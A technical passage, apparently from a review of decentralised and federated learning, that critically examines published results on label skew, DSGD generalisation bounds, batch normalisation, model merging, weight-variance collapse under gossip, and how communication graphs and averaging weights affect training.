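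Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, compared the layers of local models in a system with a server. Ten clients trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, for 100 rounds of 10 passes over their data. The researchers fed the same test images to pairs of local models and used centred kernel alignment to score the similarity of each layer's outputs from 0 to 1. Similarity fell with depth and was lowest at the classifier, the last layer. It was also lower at every layer than after training on evenly divided data. Early in training, the classifier's weight vectors were already longer for classes with more images.

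They then froze the feature layers of the finished global model and retrained only its classifier on all the clients' data. A real federated system could not do this, because it would have to collect features from every client, but the test helps show which part of the model was damaged.

| Dirichlet α | Accuracy before | After retraining the classifier | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 68.62% | 72.51% | 3.89 |
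| 0.1 | 58.55% | 64.70% | 6.15 |
| 0.05 | 52.33% | 57.53% | 5.20 |

Luo and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the classifier is the main reason for the loss of accuracy. Accuracy falls by 16.3 points between α = 0.5 and α = 0.05 with the original classifiers, and by 15.0 points with the retrained ones. All the retrained classifiers learned from the same complete dataset, so most of the drop must come from the features. The test used the global model, so it cannot distinguish features that clients lost in local training from features that averaging damaged.

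At α = 0.1, milder corrections during training raised accuracy by less than the spread between runs. Keeping the classifier's weights close to the global ones added 0.49 points, and normalising their length added 0.39.

### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Papers on decentralised training use "generalisation" for three different quantities. Here R_i(x) denotes the expected loss of a model x on new data from agent i, and R(x) denotes the mean of R_i(x) over all agents.

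- R_i(x) is the error on the agent's own unseen data.
- R(x) is the error on the global distribution.
- R(x) − f(x) is the gap between test and training loss, where f(x) is the loss on all agents' training data together. Most theorems on generalisation bound this gap.

A useless model can have a small gap. The model that always answers "cat" does equally badly on balanced training and test sets, so its gap, measured in errors, is zero. Likewise, an agent's model that has never learned about trucks does badly on both other agents' training images of trucks and new ones. Local overfitting therefore raises both R and f, and the increases mostly cancel in the gap. In the theory, it appears instead as optimisation error, the amount by which f(x) exceeds the lowest training loss any single model could reach.

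### Does a sparse graph widen the gap?

The usual way to bound the gap is through stability. If replacing one training example with a fresh one and retraining hardly changes the final model, the model cannot have depended much on that example, so its loss on its training examples should be close to its loss on new ones.

An early stability analysis of DSGD, *Stability and Generalization of the Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), gave a bound that grew worse on sparser graphs. Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm*, showed that the graph can drop out entirely. Suppose n agents hold m examples each, the losses are convex, and no gradient is longer than G. Their argument then runs as follows:

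1. Only one agent holds the replaced example, and it draws that example with probability 1/m at each step.
2. If two copies of a model take a sufficiently small gradient step on the same example, they do not move further apart. A step on the replaced example can separate them by at most 2ηG.
3. Gossip passes the separation on to other agents. Because W is doubly stochastic, it spreads the separation out without adding to the total.
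4. Averaged over all nm examples that someone could have replaced, an agent's model changes by at most 2GηT/(nm) after T steps. The gap is therefore at most 2G²ηT/(nm).

This matches the bound for a single machine that trains on all nm examples. Earlier proofs gave looser bounds because they included a step to control the consensus distance, which the new proof doesn't need. The new bound applies to every agent's own model, even when the agents' data distributions differ.

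The generalisation bound holds even if the agents never communicate, because replacing one example then affects only one agent and the average change across the network is small. But each agent has learned only from its own data, so its error on the global distribution may be very high. Le Bars and colleagues therefore stress that the optimisation error must also be small, which requires a connected graph and enough training.

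Other analyses favour dense graphs. In *Topology-aware Generalization of Decentralized SGD*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2022) proved a bound for the merged model that is best for the complete graph, followed by the exponential graph (where agents link at distances 1, 2, 4 and so on), the grid and the ring. Their proof assumes that replacing one training example changes the weights by normally distributed amounts, and the part of the bound due to decentralisation does not shrink with more data. *Towards Understanding Generalization and Stability Gaps between Centralized and Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) also finds the complete graph best for both the gap and the optimisation error.

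Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, explain why the graph disappears from some bounds. Those bounds assume that all gradients are shorter than a constant G, which then replaces the gradients' actual lengths, even though these depend on the graph and the data. Without that assumption, for strongly convex losses, their bound has three terms, proportional to the squared starting distance, the gradient noise σ² and the dissimilarity ζ², each divided by μnm. The graph enters through a constant that scales as (1 − p)/p³. This expression is about 1.4 for a torus of 16 agents and about 930 for a ring of 16.

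But a larger bound does not prove a larger gap. The stability argument depends on the gradient of each agent's loss at its own model. For the two agents with minima at 1 and −1, perfect averaging keeps both models at 0, where each agent's own gradient has length 1. With the weak mixing of the earlier example, the models settle at ±0.286 and the length falls to 0.714. If the agents never communicate, it falls to zero. Ye and colleagues bound these gradients by adding separate terms for noise, data differences, the global gradient and disagreement between models. More disagreement therefore always raises the bound, although in this example the gradients shrink as the models move apart towards their own minima.

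Le Bars and colleagues use the same gradients in a refined bound for convex losses and find that a poorly connected graph can sometimes reduce the gap. In their low-noise simulation, agents that never communicated had the smallest gap. With more noise, the graph made little difference.

Measurements on neural networks suggest the opposite. Zhu, He and colleagues trained two image-recognition networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 32 and 64 agents that all drew from the same distribution. Late in training, the gap between validation and training loss was smallest on the complete and exponential graphs, larger on the grid and largest on the ring. Early on, the gap was largest on the complete graph, perhaps because the networks trained on it fitted the data sooner. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the noise. Neither experiment tested neural networks on skewed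 labels.

More communication per step should bring DSGD closer to centralised training. In *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) study DSGD with several rounds of gossip after each gradient step. For non-convex losses and data that differ across nodes, the optimisation part of their bound shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They also conclude that a gap to centralised training remains even with infinitely many rounds, but this conclusion rests on comparing two upper bounds. Infinitely many rounds would make averaging exact, which turns DSGD into ordinary training with one large batch, so the remaining gap probably comes from the proof. Le Bars and colleagues trace a similar discrepancy in their non-convex bound to the number of examples used per step.

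Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with 50 agents on a ring at α = 0.3, where DSGD still performed clearly worse than centralised training with 20 gossip rounds. This does not test the limit either, because with equal weights on such a ring, 20 rounds shrink the slowest-decaying pattern of disagreement by only about 10%.

The bounds above hold on average over many training runs. In *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that holds for a single run with probability 1 − δ, when all agents draw from the same distribution. For convex losses, it scales as log(1/δ)/√(nm), while the earlier results implied 1/(δ√(nm)). At 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001), the factor that depends on δ falls from 1,000 to about 7.

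Ye and colleagues present their ζ² term as the first generalisation-based explanation of why DSGD performs poorly when agents' data differ greatly. The term can explain only part of that poor performance, because it vanishes as the agents collect more examples, whereas an agent with no images of trucks will keep favouring other labels however many images it has.

### Batch normalisation adds a separate problem

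Many image-recognition networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's mean over the current batch, divide by its standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. This works well if every batch is a fair sample of the whole dataset, but when labels are skewed, the mean and standard deviation differ from agent to agent.

Suppose a feature has the value 5 on cats and 1 on everything else. In a large balanced batch with 10% cats, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so normalisation gives cats a value of 3 and other images −0.33. An agent with only cats computes a mean of 5 and an agent without cats computes a mean of 1, so both normalise all their images to 0. The two agents train their later layers on incompatible inputs and then average the weights. Smaller gradient steps would not fix this, because the mismatch arises even if all agents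 have identical weights.

Two replacements for batch normalisation avoid batch statistics. Group normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over groups of features within a single image. EvoNorm combines normalisation and the activation function in one layer, and the variant that Lin and colleagues used also needs no statistics from other images. They compared batch normalisation with both replacements on CIFAR-10, using their ring of 16 agents. The last column shows results with local momentum added, which each agent builds from its own gradients.

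| Network | DSGD, α = 10 | DSGD, α = 1 | DSGD, α = 0.1 | With local momentum, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, batch normalisation | 90.94% | 88.95% | 54.66% | 57.19% |
| ResNet-20, group normalisation | 86.86% | 85.93% | 73.14% | 71.86% |
| ResNet-20, EvoNorm | 89.90% | 88.88% | 74.55% | 77.48% |
| VGG-11, no normalisation | – | – | – | 77.45% |

Batch normalisation is slightly ahead of EvoNorm at α = 10 and α = 1 but falls 20 points behind at α = 0.1, so tests on mild skew alone would give no reason to replace it. A better optimiser does not close the gap. At α = 0.1, Lin and colleagues' quasi-global momentum, built from the changes in averaged models, reached 82.20% with EvoNorm but only 58.16% with batch normalisation.

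Normalisation is only part of the problem. VGG-11 had no normalisation layers, but with local momentum it still lost 11 points when α fell from 10 to 0.1.

Lin and colleagues recommend EvoNorm over group normalisation, but it was not always more accurate in their experiments. On ImageNet-32, a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, they tried two kinds of momentum at two levels of skew. Group normalisation was more accurate in three of the four cases, by between 1.9 and 7.3 points. In the fourth, with local momentum at α = 0.1, group normalisation did not converge while EvoNorm reached 16.71%, so EvoNorm looks like the safer choice.

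### Regularising the local training

One response to overfitting is to keep each local model close to the average. FedProx, a method for systems with a server, adds the penalty (μ/2)‖x − x̄‖² to the local loss, where x̄ is the global model at the start of the round and μ sets the penalty's strength. Mendieta, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Local Learning Matters*, object that this also limits what a client can learn from its data before the next exchange. They propose ordinary regularisation instead, so that each client learns features that generalise beyond its own data.

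They tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, with a server and 16 clients at α = 0.5. The clients trained a ResNet-56 for 25 rounds, with 20 passes over their data per round. The baseline, FedAvg, simply averages the clients' models. The last column gives the largest curvature of the loss at the final global model. A lower value means that small changes to the weights increase the loss less.

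| Method | Change to local training | Accuracy | Largest curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | None | 52.9% | 297 |
| FedProx | Penalises distance from the global model | 53.0% | 270 |
| MOON | Pulls features towards those of the global model | 55.3% | 252 |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 54.0% | 216 |
| Stochastic depth | Skips layers at random | 55.5% | 215 |
| GradAug | Trains thinner sub-networks on resized images to match the full network | 57.1% | 167 |

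GradAug beat every method designed for differing data. MOON also does well, but needs about three times the memory and computation of FedAvg. The FedProx result supports the argument less than it appears to. Mendieta and colleagues used the best μ they found, 0.0001, which penalises a model one unit away from the global one by only 0.00005. The test therefore shows that FedProx did not help, but hardly measures the harm of a strong restraint. Regularisation also improves ordinary training, so some of GradAug's gain may be unrelated to differing data.

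Accuracy rises almost consistently as curvature falls. Mendieta and colleagues also expected good methods to make the curvature similar across clients, but the evidence is mixed. Mixup had a larger mismatch in the size of the curvature than FedAvg but was more accurate. GradAug had the smallest mismatch in size but the largest in direction. Mendieta and colleagues then designed FedAlign, which needs less computation because it regularises only the last block of the network, where they consider overfitting most likely.

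Their argument applies only partly to DSGD. A client that makes 20 passes over its data between exchanges has time to learn a lot and to overfit. An agent that exchanges models after every step has little time for either, and on a sparse graph it can learn about classes missing from its own data only through the pull towards its neighbours' models.

Sharpness-aware minimisation aims for low curvature directly. The agent first moves a short distance in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, then returns and applies that gradient to its original model. This favours regions where the loss stays low nearby, but each step needs a second gradient. The method should suit gossip, because averaging moves every model a little. Near a minimum, a shift of length d along the steepest direction raises the loss by about half the curvature times d². For d = 0.1, the loss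 rises by about 1.5 at FedAvg's curvature in the table and 0.8 at GradAug's.

DFedSAM, by Shi and colleagues, brings sharpness-aware steps to decentralised training. Li and colleagues report that adding multiple gossip steps significantly improved DFedSAM's generalisation. This is evidence that better averaging helps, but it does not show how much the sharpness-aware steps contribute.

### Learning from the neighbours' outputs

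Agents can also pass on knowledge by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. *Cross-feature Contrastive Loss for Decentralized Deep Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Aketi and Roy, 2024) describes two earlier methods that work without a server. Def-KT replaces gossip averaging with mutual distillation between agents, but trains only some of the agents at a time. IDKD uses a public dataset and a detector for unfamiliar images to make the agents' data more alike, but a suitable public dataset must be available.

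Aketi and Roy's own method needs no extra data and keeps gossip averaging. It compares features from the last hidden layer, just before the classifier. Each agent already receives its neighbours' models, so it can run them on its own images. The method adds two terms to the usual loss:

- The model-variant term is the squared distance between the agent's features for an image and the features that each neighbour's model gives for the same image.
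- The data-variant term is the squared distance between the agent's features for an image and the average features of that image's class in the neighbourhood. To supply this average, each neighbour runs the agent's model on its own batch and sends back the sum of the features for each class, with the number of images.

Both terms only pull features together, despite the word "contrastive". The data-variant term acts only on classes in the agent's own batch, so it provides no direct training on absent classes. The model-variant term may do more to preserve features that distinguish those classes. If a neighbour has learned to tell trucks from ships, its features for a cat probably still reflect that distinction, and the term trains the agent to reproduce them.

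The second exchange involves little data. A standard ResNet-20 has 64 features in its last hidden layer, so ten classes require 640 sums and ten counts, whereas the model has roughly 270,000 weights. The extra computation is more noticeable because every agent must run each neighbour's model on its own batch.

Aketi and Roy trained ResNet-20 with EvoNorm on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data, with agents on a ring. They report the merged model's accuracy over three runs. Both methods in the table use quasi-global momentum and differ only in their loss function.

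| Agents | α | Usual loss | With the two extra terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.1 | 85.95 ± 1.64% | 86.63 ± 0.52% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 77.16 ± 7.02% | 81.29 ± 0.36% |
| 32 | 0.1 | 84.91 ± 0.56% | 85.25 ± 0.52% |
| 32 | 0.01 | 75.70 ± 0.80% | 77.60 ± 1.58% |

At α = 0.1, the gains of 0.7 and 0.3 points are smaller than the spread between runs with the usual loss. At α = 0.01, the gains are larger, at 4.1 and 1.9 points, but three runs are few when results vary this much. The new loss may also have had a small advantage because it had two extra weights to tune, each chosen from four values. With 16 agents at α = 0.01, the clearer benefit may be consistency, since the spread between runs fell from 7.02 points to 0.36, although with 32 agents the spread rose from 0.80 to 1.58.

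## What averaging does to models that have diverged

Every round of gossip averages the agents' model parameters, and a common claim is that this does harm when the agents' data differ. Li, Li and Varshney (2020), in *Decentralized Federated Learning via Mutual Knowledge Transfer*, argue that client drift pulls the averaged model towards the mean of the agents' own optima, which may be far from the global optimum. They expect slow and unstable convergence even if all agents start from the same model. They propose Def-KT instead, the mutual distillation method from the previous section.

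In the earlier example, where the two agents have minima at 0 and 4, averaging gives 2 and misses the global minimum at 3. But the global loss at 2 is 4, which equals the loss at agent 2's optimum and is far below the loss of 12 at agent 1's. For convex losses, the loss of an averaged model never exceeds the average of the individual models' losses. It can exceed that average when the loss is not convex, as with neural networks.

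### Barriers between good models

Zhu and colleagues, whose work on a single global merge is the most direct test of the claim, call a set of models mergeable if

R(Σ w_i x_i) ≤ Σ w_i R(x_i)

for some weights w_i that are not negative and sum to 1. As before, R is the expected loss on the global distribution. Taken literally, every set of models passes, because giving one model all the weight makes the two sides equal. The inequality becomes a real test once the weights are fixed in advance, and the merged model in the experiments gives every agent the weight 1/n. Even then, a merged model can pass and still be worse than the best local model.

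Two good models fail the test if the loss rises enough along the straight line between them, a rise known as a loss barrier. Even a tiny network can produce one. Suppose it takes a number z and outputs max(0, u₁z) + max(0, u₂z). With u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, the network computes the absolute value of z. With u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 1, it computes the same thing, because the two hidden units have swapped places. The average of the two networks has u₁ = u₂ = 0 and outputs zero for every input.

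Swapping the second network's units back before averaging would remove this barrier. Finding the right order is much harder in a large network. A single layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orderings, so two networks with different random starting weights are very unlikely to end up with the same one.

According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers had previously averaged networks successfully when the networks had started from the same pretrained checkpoint, had trained on the same data distribution, or had first been aligned by reordering one network's units to match the other's. Agents with skewed data and different random initialisations meet none of these conditions.

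### Averaging shrinks unrelated weights

Averaging can also damage networks before they have learned anything. If N models have independent random weights with variances σ_i², the variance of the averaged weights is (1/N²) Σ σ_i². If every variance is σ², this is σ²/N, so averaging 50 such models leaves a fiftieth of the original variance.

The size of the weights matters because signals pass through many layers in turn. The usual Xavier initialisation gives the weights of a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), which keeps signals and gradients at roughly the same size from layer to layer. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2024) show in *Vanishing Variance Problem in Fully Decentralized Neural-Network Systems* that gossip can undo this. They connected 50 agents to eight neighbours each and trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Every agent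 started from its own random weights. After each batch, it replaced its model with an equal mix of that model and the mean of its neighbours' models.

Within ten rounds, the variance of the layer weights in the agent examined had fallen nearly 50-fold. The formula gives about the same reduction for 50 independent models, which suggests that the agents had almost reached the average of all their random starts. If the variance falls 50-fold in each of LeNet-5's four trained layers, the typical weight becomes about 7 times smaller, and the signal at the output about 2,500 times smaller. The gradients also shrink, and accuracy plateaus for a long time before rising.

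Another experiment separates this effect from client drift. The plateau disappeared when Tian and colleagues connected all agents through one central node and gave them evenly distributed data. It returned when they averaged all the randomly initialised models once before training and gave every agent the result. The agents had not trained before this averaging, so differences in their data cannot have caused the plateau.

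One remedy is to rescale each layer after averaging so that its variance equals the mean variance of the models that were averaged. This brought the agents to 90% accuracy nearly ten times faster than plain averaging. It was also faster than a combination of two older workarounds, in which agents send only part of their weights and train for a while before connecting. With 50 agents and α = 0.5, rescaling took 120 training steps to bring most agents to 90% accuracy, against 358 for the combination. With 1,000 agents and four training steps between exchanges, the figures were 163 and 947.

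The agents could avoid the problem by starting from the same weights, for example by using the same random seed. Tian and colleagues reject a shared start because they regard it as a form of centralisation, but sharing a single number seems a small concession. Rescaling also cannot repair a barrier caused by reordered units. In the absolute value example, all the averaged weights are zero, so they stay zero after rescaling.

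### A single merge after rare exchanges

These mechanisms suggest that merging models should fail badly if they started from different weights and trained on skewed data. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 32 agents on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small images in 200 classes, at α = 0.1. The agents trained either a ResNet-18 from random weights or a pretrained vision transformer, CLIP ViT-B/32.

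Training lasted 300 rounds. In each round, an agent took 100 local steps with batches of 128 images, then exchanged models with one random peer with probability 0.2. An agent therefore took part in about 60 exchanges over 30,000 steps. After the last round, all agents averaged their models once.

The comparison methods were FedAvg and one-shot FedAvg, in which agents train alone and average their models once at the end. When exchanges were rare, local models performed poorly on the global distribution, hardly better than models that had trained alone. A single merge at the end then raised accuracy sharply, nearly to the level of FedAvg. Without any exchanges during training, the final merge did not produce a similar gain. The paper reports these accuracies only as curves, which show the direction of the result but not its exact size.

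In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 16 agents at α = 0.1. In every round, they merged the local models and tested the result without giving it to the agents. With rare exchanges, the merged model was always more accurate than the local models. With no exchanges, its accuracy stayed close to zero (random guessing gets 1%). The exchanges therefore kept the models mergeable, although they barely improved the accuracy of the local models.

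This contradicts the claim that averaging models trained on heterogeneous data must harm generalisation. It is still consistent with the evidence that drift harms performance, because a merged model can be much better than the local models and still worse than one trained on all the data together. Li, Li and Varshney compare averaging with distillation rather than with leaving the models unmerged.

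Accounts of this work differ on how close the merged model comes to other methods. The published paper describes its performance as "close to that of federated learning". Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Single Merging Suffices*, another version of the same work, that the merge is enough to match server-based training, and in a blog post that it "matches fully synchronized training". The published paper's wording is the most cautious and fits the evidence best. FedAvg with 100 local steps per round itself suffers from drift at α = 0.1, so matching FedAvg is not the same as matching exact averaging after every step.

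The 32 agents held 4,096 images each, or 131,072 in total, which is more than the dataset contains. Some agents must therefore have shared images, so their data differed slightly less than it would have under a strict partition. Zhu and colleagues chose learning rates and batch sizes by accuracy on the global test distribution. This probably inflates every method's accuracy a little, but it cannot explain a jump between two consecutive rounds of one run.

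Merging helped with 16 and 32 agents, with SGD and AdamW, at α = 0.1 and α = 1, and on random, ring and exponential graphs. All the tasks were image classification. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, D-PSGD, an early version of DSGD, already ended by averaging the models, but its tests used identically distributed data.

### Why so few exchanges may be enough

Sixty exchanges over 30,000 steps mix the models faster than one might expect. Suppose agents meet in random pairs and both take the mean of their models. With 32 agents and an exchange probability of 0.2, each round then removes about a tenth of the squared disagreement on average, similar to the guarantee for a ring of 16 agents that exchange in every round. Without training, the squared differences between the randomly initialised models would fall to one per cent of their initial size in about 42 rounds.

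The agents start from different weights, but for most of the 300 rounds they have probably had a nearly common starting point, so the result is less surprising than a successful merge of independently trained networks would be. The shrinking variance of early averages should also affect a ResNet less than LeNet-5, because the ResNet's normalisation layers rescale the signals.

Different starting points don't fully explain why merging fails without exchanges between agents. Zhu and colleagues report the same failure with CLIP, even though all agents began from the same pretrained state. After 30,000 steps on skewed data, the models had moved too far apart to merge well.

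The poor local models are easier to explain. As described in the previous section, local training makes each agent predict the labels in its own data too often. If the agents had identical features and differed only in the last layer, merging would always satisfy the inequality above, because cross-entropy is convex in that layer's weights. Opposite biases would also cancel, so averaging an agent that overrates cats and underrates trucks with one that does the reverse would give a more balanced model. This probably explains much of the gain, but the experiments do not separate the effect of the last layer from that of the rest of the network.

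Zhu and colleagues also plot the loss of weighted averages of 16 local models before the final merge. They describe the models as lying on a ring of high loss around a basin of low loss. The basin is informative, but any 16 models would form a ring in this plot, because it places them at the corners of a regular polygon and their averages inside.

The plot's loss scale runs from 3.5 to 4.7, which corresponds to typical probabilities of 3.0% down to 0.9% for the correct class. A uniform guess among 200 classes would give 0.5%. The mixtures near the centre are clearly better than the local models, though they still assign the correct class a low probability.

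### Disagreement as a penalty on sharp minima

Disagreement between agents also changes where the merged model goes, and this may sometimes be useful. Suppose first that all agents have the same loss f. Agent i's model is x̄ + δ_i, where δ_i is its deviation from the merged model, and the merged model moves against the mean of the gradients at these n points. Expanding the gradients around x̄ gives a first-order part, which cancels because the deviations sum to zero, and a second-order part, which does not. Apart from higher-order terms, the merged model therefore descends on

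f(x) + ½ Tr(∇²f(x) Γ), with Γ = (1/n) Σ δ_i δ_iᵀ,

where each step treats Γ as fixed. The matrix ∇²f(x) contains the curvatures of the loss, Γ describes how the agents disagree, and the trace of Γ is the squared consensus distance Ξ². The second term is a penalty on curvature in the directions of disagreement. With a single parameter, it is ½f″(x)Ξ². If Ξ² = 0.01, a minimum with curvature 100 incurs a penalty of 0.5 and a minimum with curvature 4 a penalty of only 0.02. The merged model thus prefers flat minima, much as in sharpness-aware minimisation, but without a second gradient per step.

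When the agents' data differ, each gradient belongs to a different loss f_i, so the first-order part no longer cancels and leaves (1/n) Σ ∇²f_i(x̄)δ_i. For the two agents that settled at 1.875 and 3.375, the curvatures are 1 and 3 and the deviations are −0.75 and 0.75, so this term is 0.75. The global gradient at their mean is −0.75. The two cancel, which is why the merged model stops short of the optimum.

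Zhu and colleagues present their analysis for differing data, but they take their formula for the merged model's movement from earlier work on identically distributed data and leave out this first-order remainder. The omission is serious because a first-order term generally outweighs a second-order one when disagreement is small, which is exactly when their theory predicts a benefit.

### The conditions of the theory

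The convergence bound in Zhu and colleagues' detailed proof has the form

T = O(σ²/(nε²) + 1/ε + (1/ε) Σ U_t),

with constants and the starting loss gap left out. The first two terms are those of centralised training with one large batch. U_t collects the effects of disagreement at step t. If U_t is never positive, the merged model of DSGD has a bound as good as that of centralised training, or better. Neither ζ nor p appears directly, in contrast to the drift term of Koloskova and colleagues.

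The bound is implicit because its sum runs over all T steps, so T appears on both sides. It gives a number of steps only if we already know how U_t behaves during training. The argument that U_t does not become positive holds only under several conditions.

The first concerns the step size. The leading part of U_t is (ηL − 1) times the product of the gradients of the loss and the curvature penalty. Zhu and colleagues assume that this product is negative because curvature in neural networks often rises as the loss falls, which is known as progressive sharpening. The leading part is then negative only if η exceeds 1/L. But the theorem in the main text allows only step sizes up to 1/L, for which this term would slow training.

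Disagreement is predicted to help only with large steps because, with progressive sharpening, the penalty works against the loss gradient and so shortens each step. For example, with the loss ½x², for which L = 1, a step size of 1.5 takes a model from x = 1 past the minimum to −0.5, where the loss is 0.125. Shortening that step by a tenth takes the model to −0.35, where the loss is only 0.061. With a step size of 0.5, the same shortening leaves the model at 0.55 instead of 0.5, farther from the minimum. The predicted speed-up thus comes from correcting an overshoot, which a smaller step size would also correct.

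Such large steps also keep the gradient noise high. Zhu and colleagues compensate with more agents, whose number must exceed a multiple of σ²/ε. Making ε ten times smaller raises this minimum tenfold, so the result does not cover arbitrarily high accuracy for a fixed network.

The sharpening assumption is too strong. It requires the product of the two gradients to be strictly negative at every x, but the product is zero wherever the loss gradient is zero, so no smooth loss with a minimum can satisfy it. A further assumption keeps the global gradient above a positive bound, which at best restricts the result to the part of training before convergence.

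Disagreement must also be small. The proof bounds Ξ by √(24(1 − p)(φ² + σ²))·η/p, where φ² bounds the mean squared length of the local gradients. The condition η > 1/L rules out reducing disagreement in the usual way, by taking smaller steps, so only better mixing remains. At p = 0.1, the bound on Ξ is about 46 times η√(φ² + σ²), which is not small. Without communication, p is zero and the bound becomes infinite. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why isolated models do not merge, but an infinite upper bound shows only that the guarantee no longer applies.

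The theorem also assumes that all agents start from the same model and exchange after every step. In most of the experiments, agents started from different random models, and in all of them agents took 100 steps per round. The experiments are good evidence that merging works in these settings. The theory makes it plausible that merging favours flat minima, but it therefore explains little about why merging succeeds on skewed data.

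### Early or late communication

Zhu and colleagues tested when agents should communicate frequently if they can do so for only a short time. They divided training on CIFAR-100 into 10 or 20 windows. In one window, all agents averaged their models exactly in every round, and in the others they communicated only rarely. Final accuracy was clearly higher when the window of frequent averaging came late in training.

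Accuracy also rose sharply when exact averaging began and fell quickly when it stopped. This favours the last window, because its agents have just merged when the final test takes place, whereas agents with an early window have had many rounds to drift apart again. Adding one final merge to every schedule would show whether late communication improves the merged model or only brings the local models closer to it.

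Kong and colleagues gave the opposite advice for agents with identically distributed data. They divided training into phases at each drop in the learning rate, then used gossip in one phase and exact averaging in the others. Disagreement between the agents' models, measured as consensus distance, affected final accuracy most in the first phase, and in later phases a large distance could even help.

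Their theory suggests why the early phase matters. DSGD converges as fast as centralised training if the squared consensus distance stays below a critical value,

Ξ² ≤ ησ²/(Ln) + ‖∇f(x̄)‖²/(8L²).

The squared disagreement left after gossip grows with the square of the learning rate, η². Cutting η to a tenth therefore reduces it about 100-fold, but reduces the noise part of the critical value only tenfold. Ordinary gossip may thus keep the models close enough late in training, while agents may need several rounds of gossip per gradient step early on. Kong and colleagues show that about ln(1 + ηLn)/p rounds are enough, which is 29 for a ring of 16 with η = 1/L.

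Zhu and colleagues recommend more communication towards the end of training because of a similar condition, which tolerates less disagreement between models as the global gradient shrinks. But in their bound, disagreement also depends on the learning rate, and a sharp enough drop in that rate would reverse the recommendation.

The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different kinds of damage. Kong and colleagues use exact averaging after an early gossip phase, which removes the disagreement between local models long before the final test. Any lasting harm must therefore come from the merged model's position in parameter space. Zhu and colleagues test local models that may still be far apart, and late averaging brings them together. Agents could follow both pieces of advice by communicating often while the learning rate is high, rarely afterwards, and merging once at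 the end. Neither paper tests this schedule on skewed data.

### The price of a final merge

A final merge needs no server. In ring all-reduce, each of the n agents cuts its model into n pieces, and the agents pass partial sums around a ring until everyone has the exact average. Each agent sends about two models' worth of data, however many agents take part. If the agents did this in each of 300 rounds, each would send about 600 models' worth. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, each agent sends about 60 in the rare exchanges and 2 more in the final merge, which is about a tenth as much.

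The merge requires every agent to be reachable, which may be difficult with phones or sensors. Zhu and colleagues therefore also replaced the merge with gossip on an exponential graph of 32 agents. One round raised accuracy substantially, and they report results comparable to an exact merge. They also tried five rounds, which is enough for all 32 agents to reach the exact average if each averages equally with a partner 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places away in successive rounds.

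On a ring of 32 agents, gossip is a poor substitute for exact averaging. In the worst case, it would take about 180 rounds, or about 360 transfers per agent. Ring all-reduce computes the exact average over the same links with only as much communication as a single gossip round.

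## Choosing the communication graph and the averaging weights

The mixing rate p measures how fast averaging over a graph removes disagreement, but it does not reflect how the data is distributed across agents, which also matters. If an agent and its neighbours together hold the same mix of labels as the whole network, one round of averaging gives the agent a gradient close to the global one, even on a ring.

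Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues (2022), in *Refined Convergence and Topology Learning for Decentralized SGD with Heterogeneous Data*, call the relevant quantity neighbourhood heterogeneity. It is the mean squared distance between the global gradient and the gradient an agent obtains by averaging over its neighbourhood. Without batch noise, which they include, it is

(1/n) Σ_i ‖Σ_j w_ij ∇f_j(x) − ∇f(x)‖².

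If the agents never communicate, this equals the gradient dissimilarity. With averaging it is at most (1 − p)ζ², and it can be zero.

### One ring, two arrangements

Suppose eight agents form a ring, four holding only class A and four only class B. The classes can alternate (ABABABAB) or form two blocks (AAAABBBB). Both arrangements have the same mixing matrix and therefore the same p, which is 0.27 if each agent gives its own model a weight of ½ and 0.35 if it gives itself and its two neighbours ⅓ each.

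The numerical comparison uses the two losses of equal curvature from the earlier examples, ½(x − 1)² for class A and ½(x + 1)² for class B, with ζ² = 1 and the global minimum at 0. The last two columns give the root-mean-square distance from 0 at which the models settle with a step size of 0.1.

| Weight on own model | Neighbourhood heterogeneity, alternating | Same, two blocks | Distance from minimum, alternating | Same, two blocks |
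| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.34 |
| ⅓ | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

If each agent in the alternating ring gives its own model a weight of ½, every neighbourhood is half A and half B by weight. Agents at the global minimum step away from it in opposite directions, and one averaging step returns them all to it. When the classes are arranged in two blocks, four of the eight agents have neighbours only of their own class.

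However, the balance depends on the weights. If each node gives itself weight w, neighbourhood heterogeneity is (2w − 1)² in the alternating ring and (1 + w²)/2 in the blocks. The alternating ring is better balanced for any w between 1/7 and 1, which covers the usual choices, and the blocks are better balanced below 1/7. Even at w = 0, the alternating ring settles closer to the minimum because its errors change sign from round to round and largely cancel. Neighbourhood heterogeneity does not account for this cancellation because it describes a single round.

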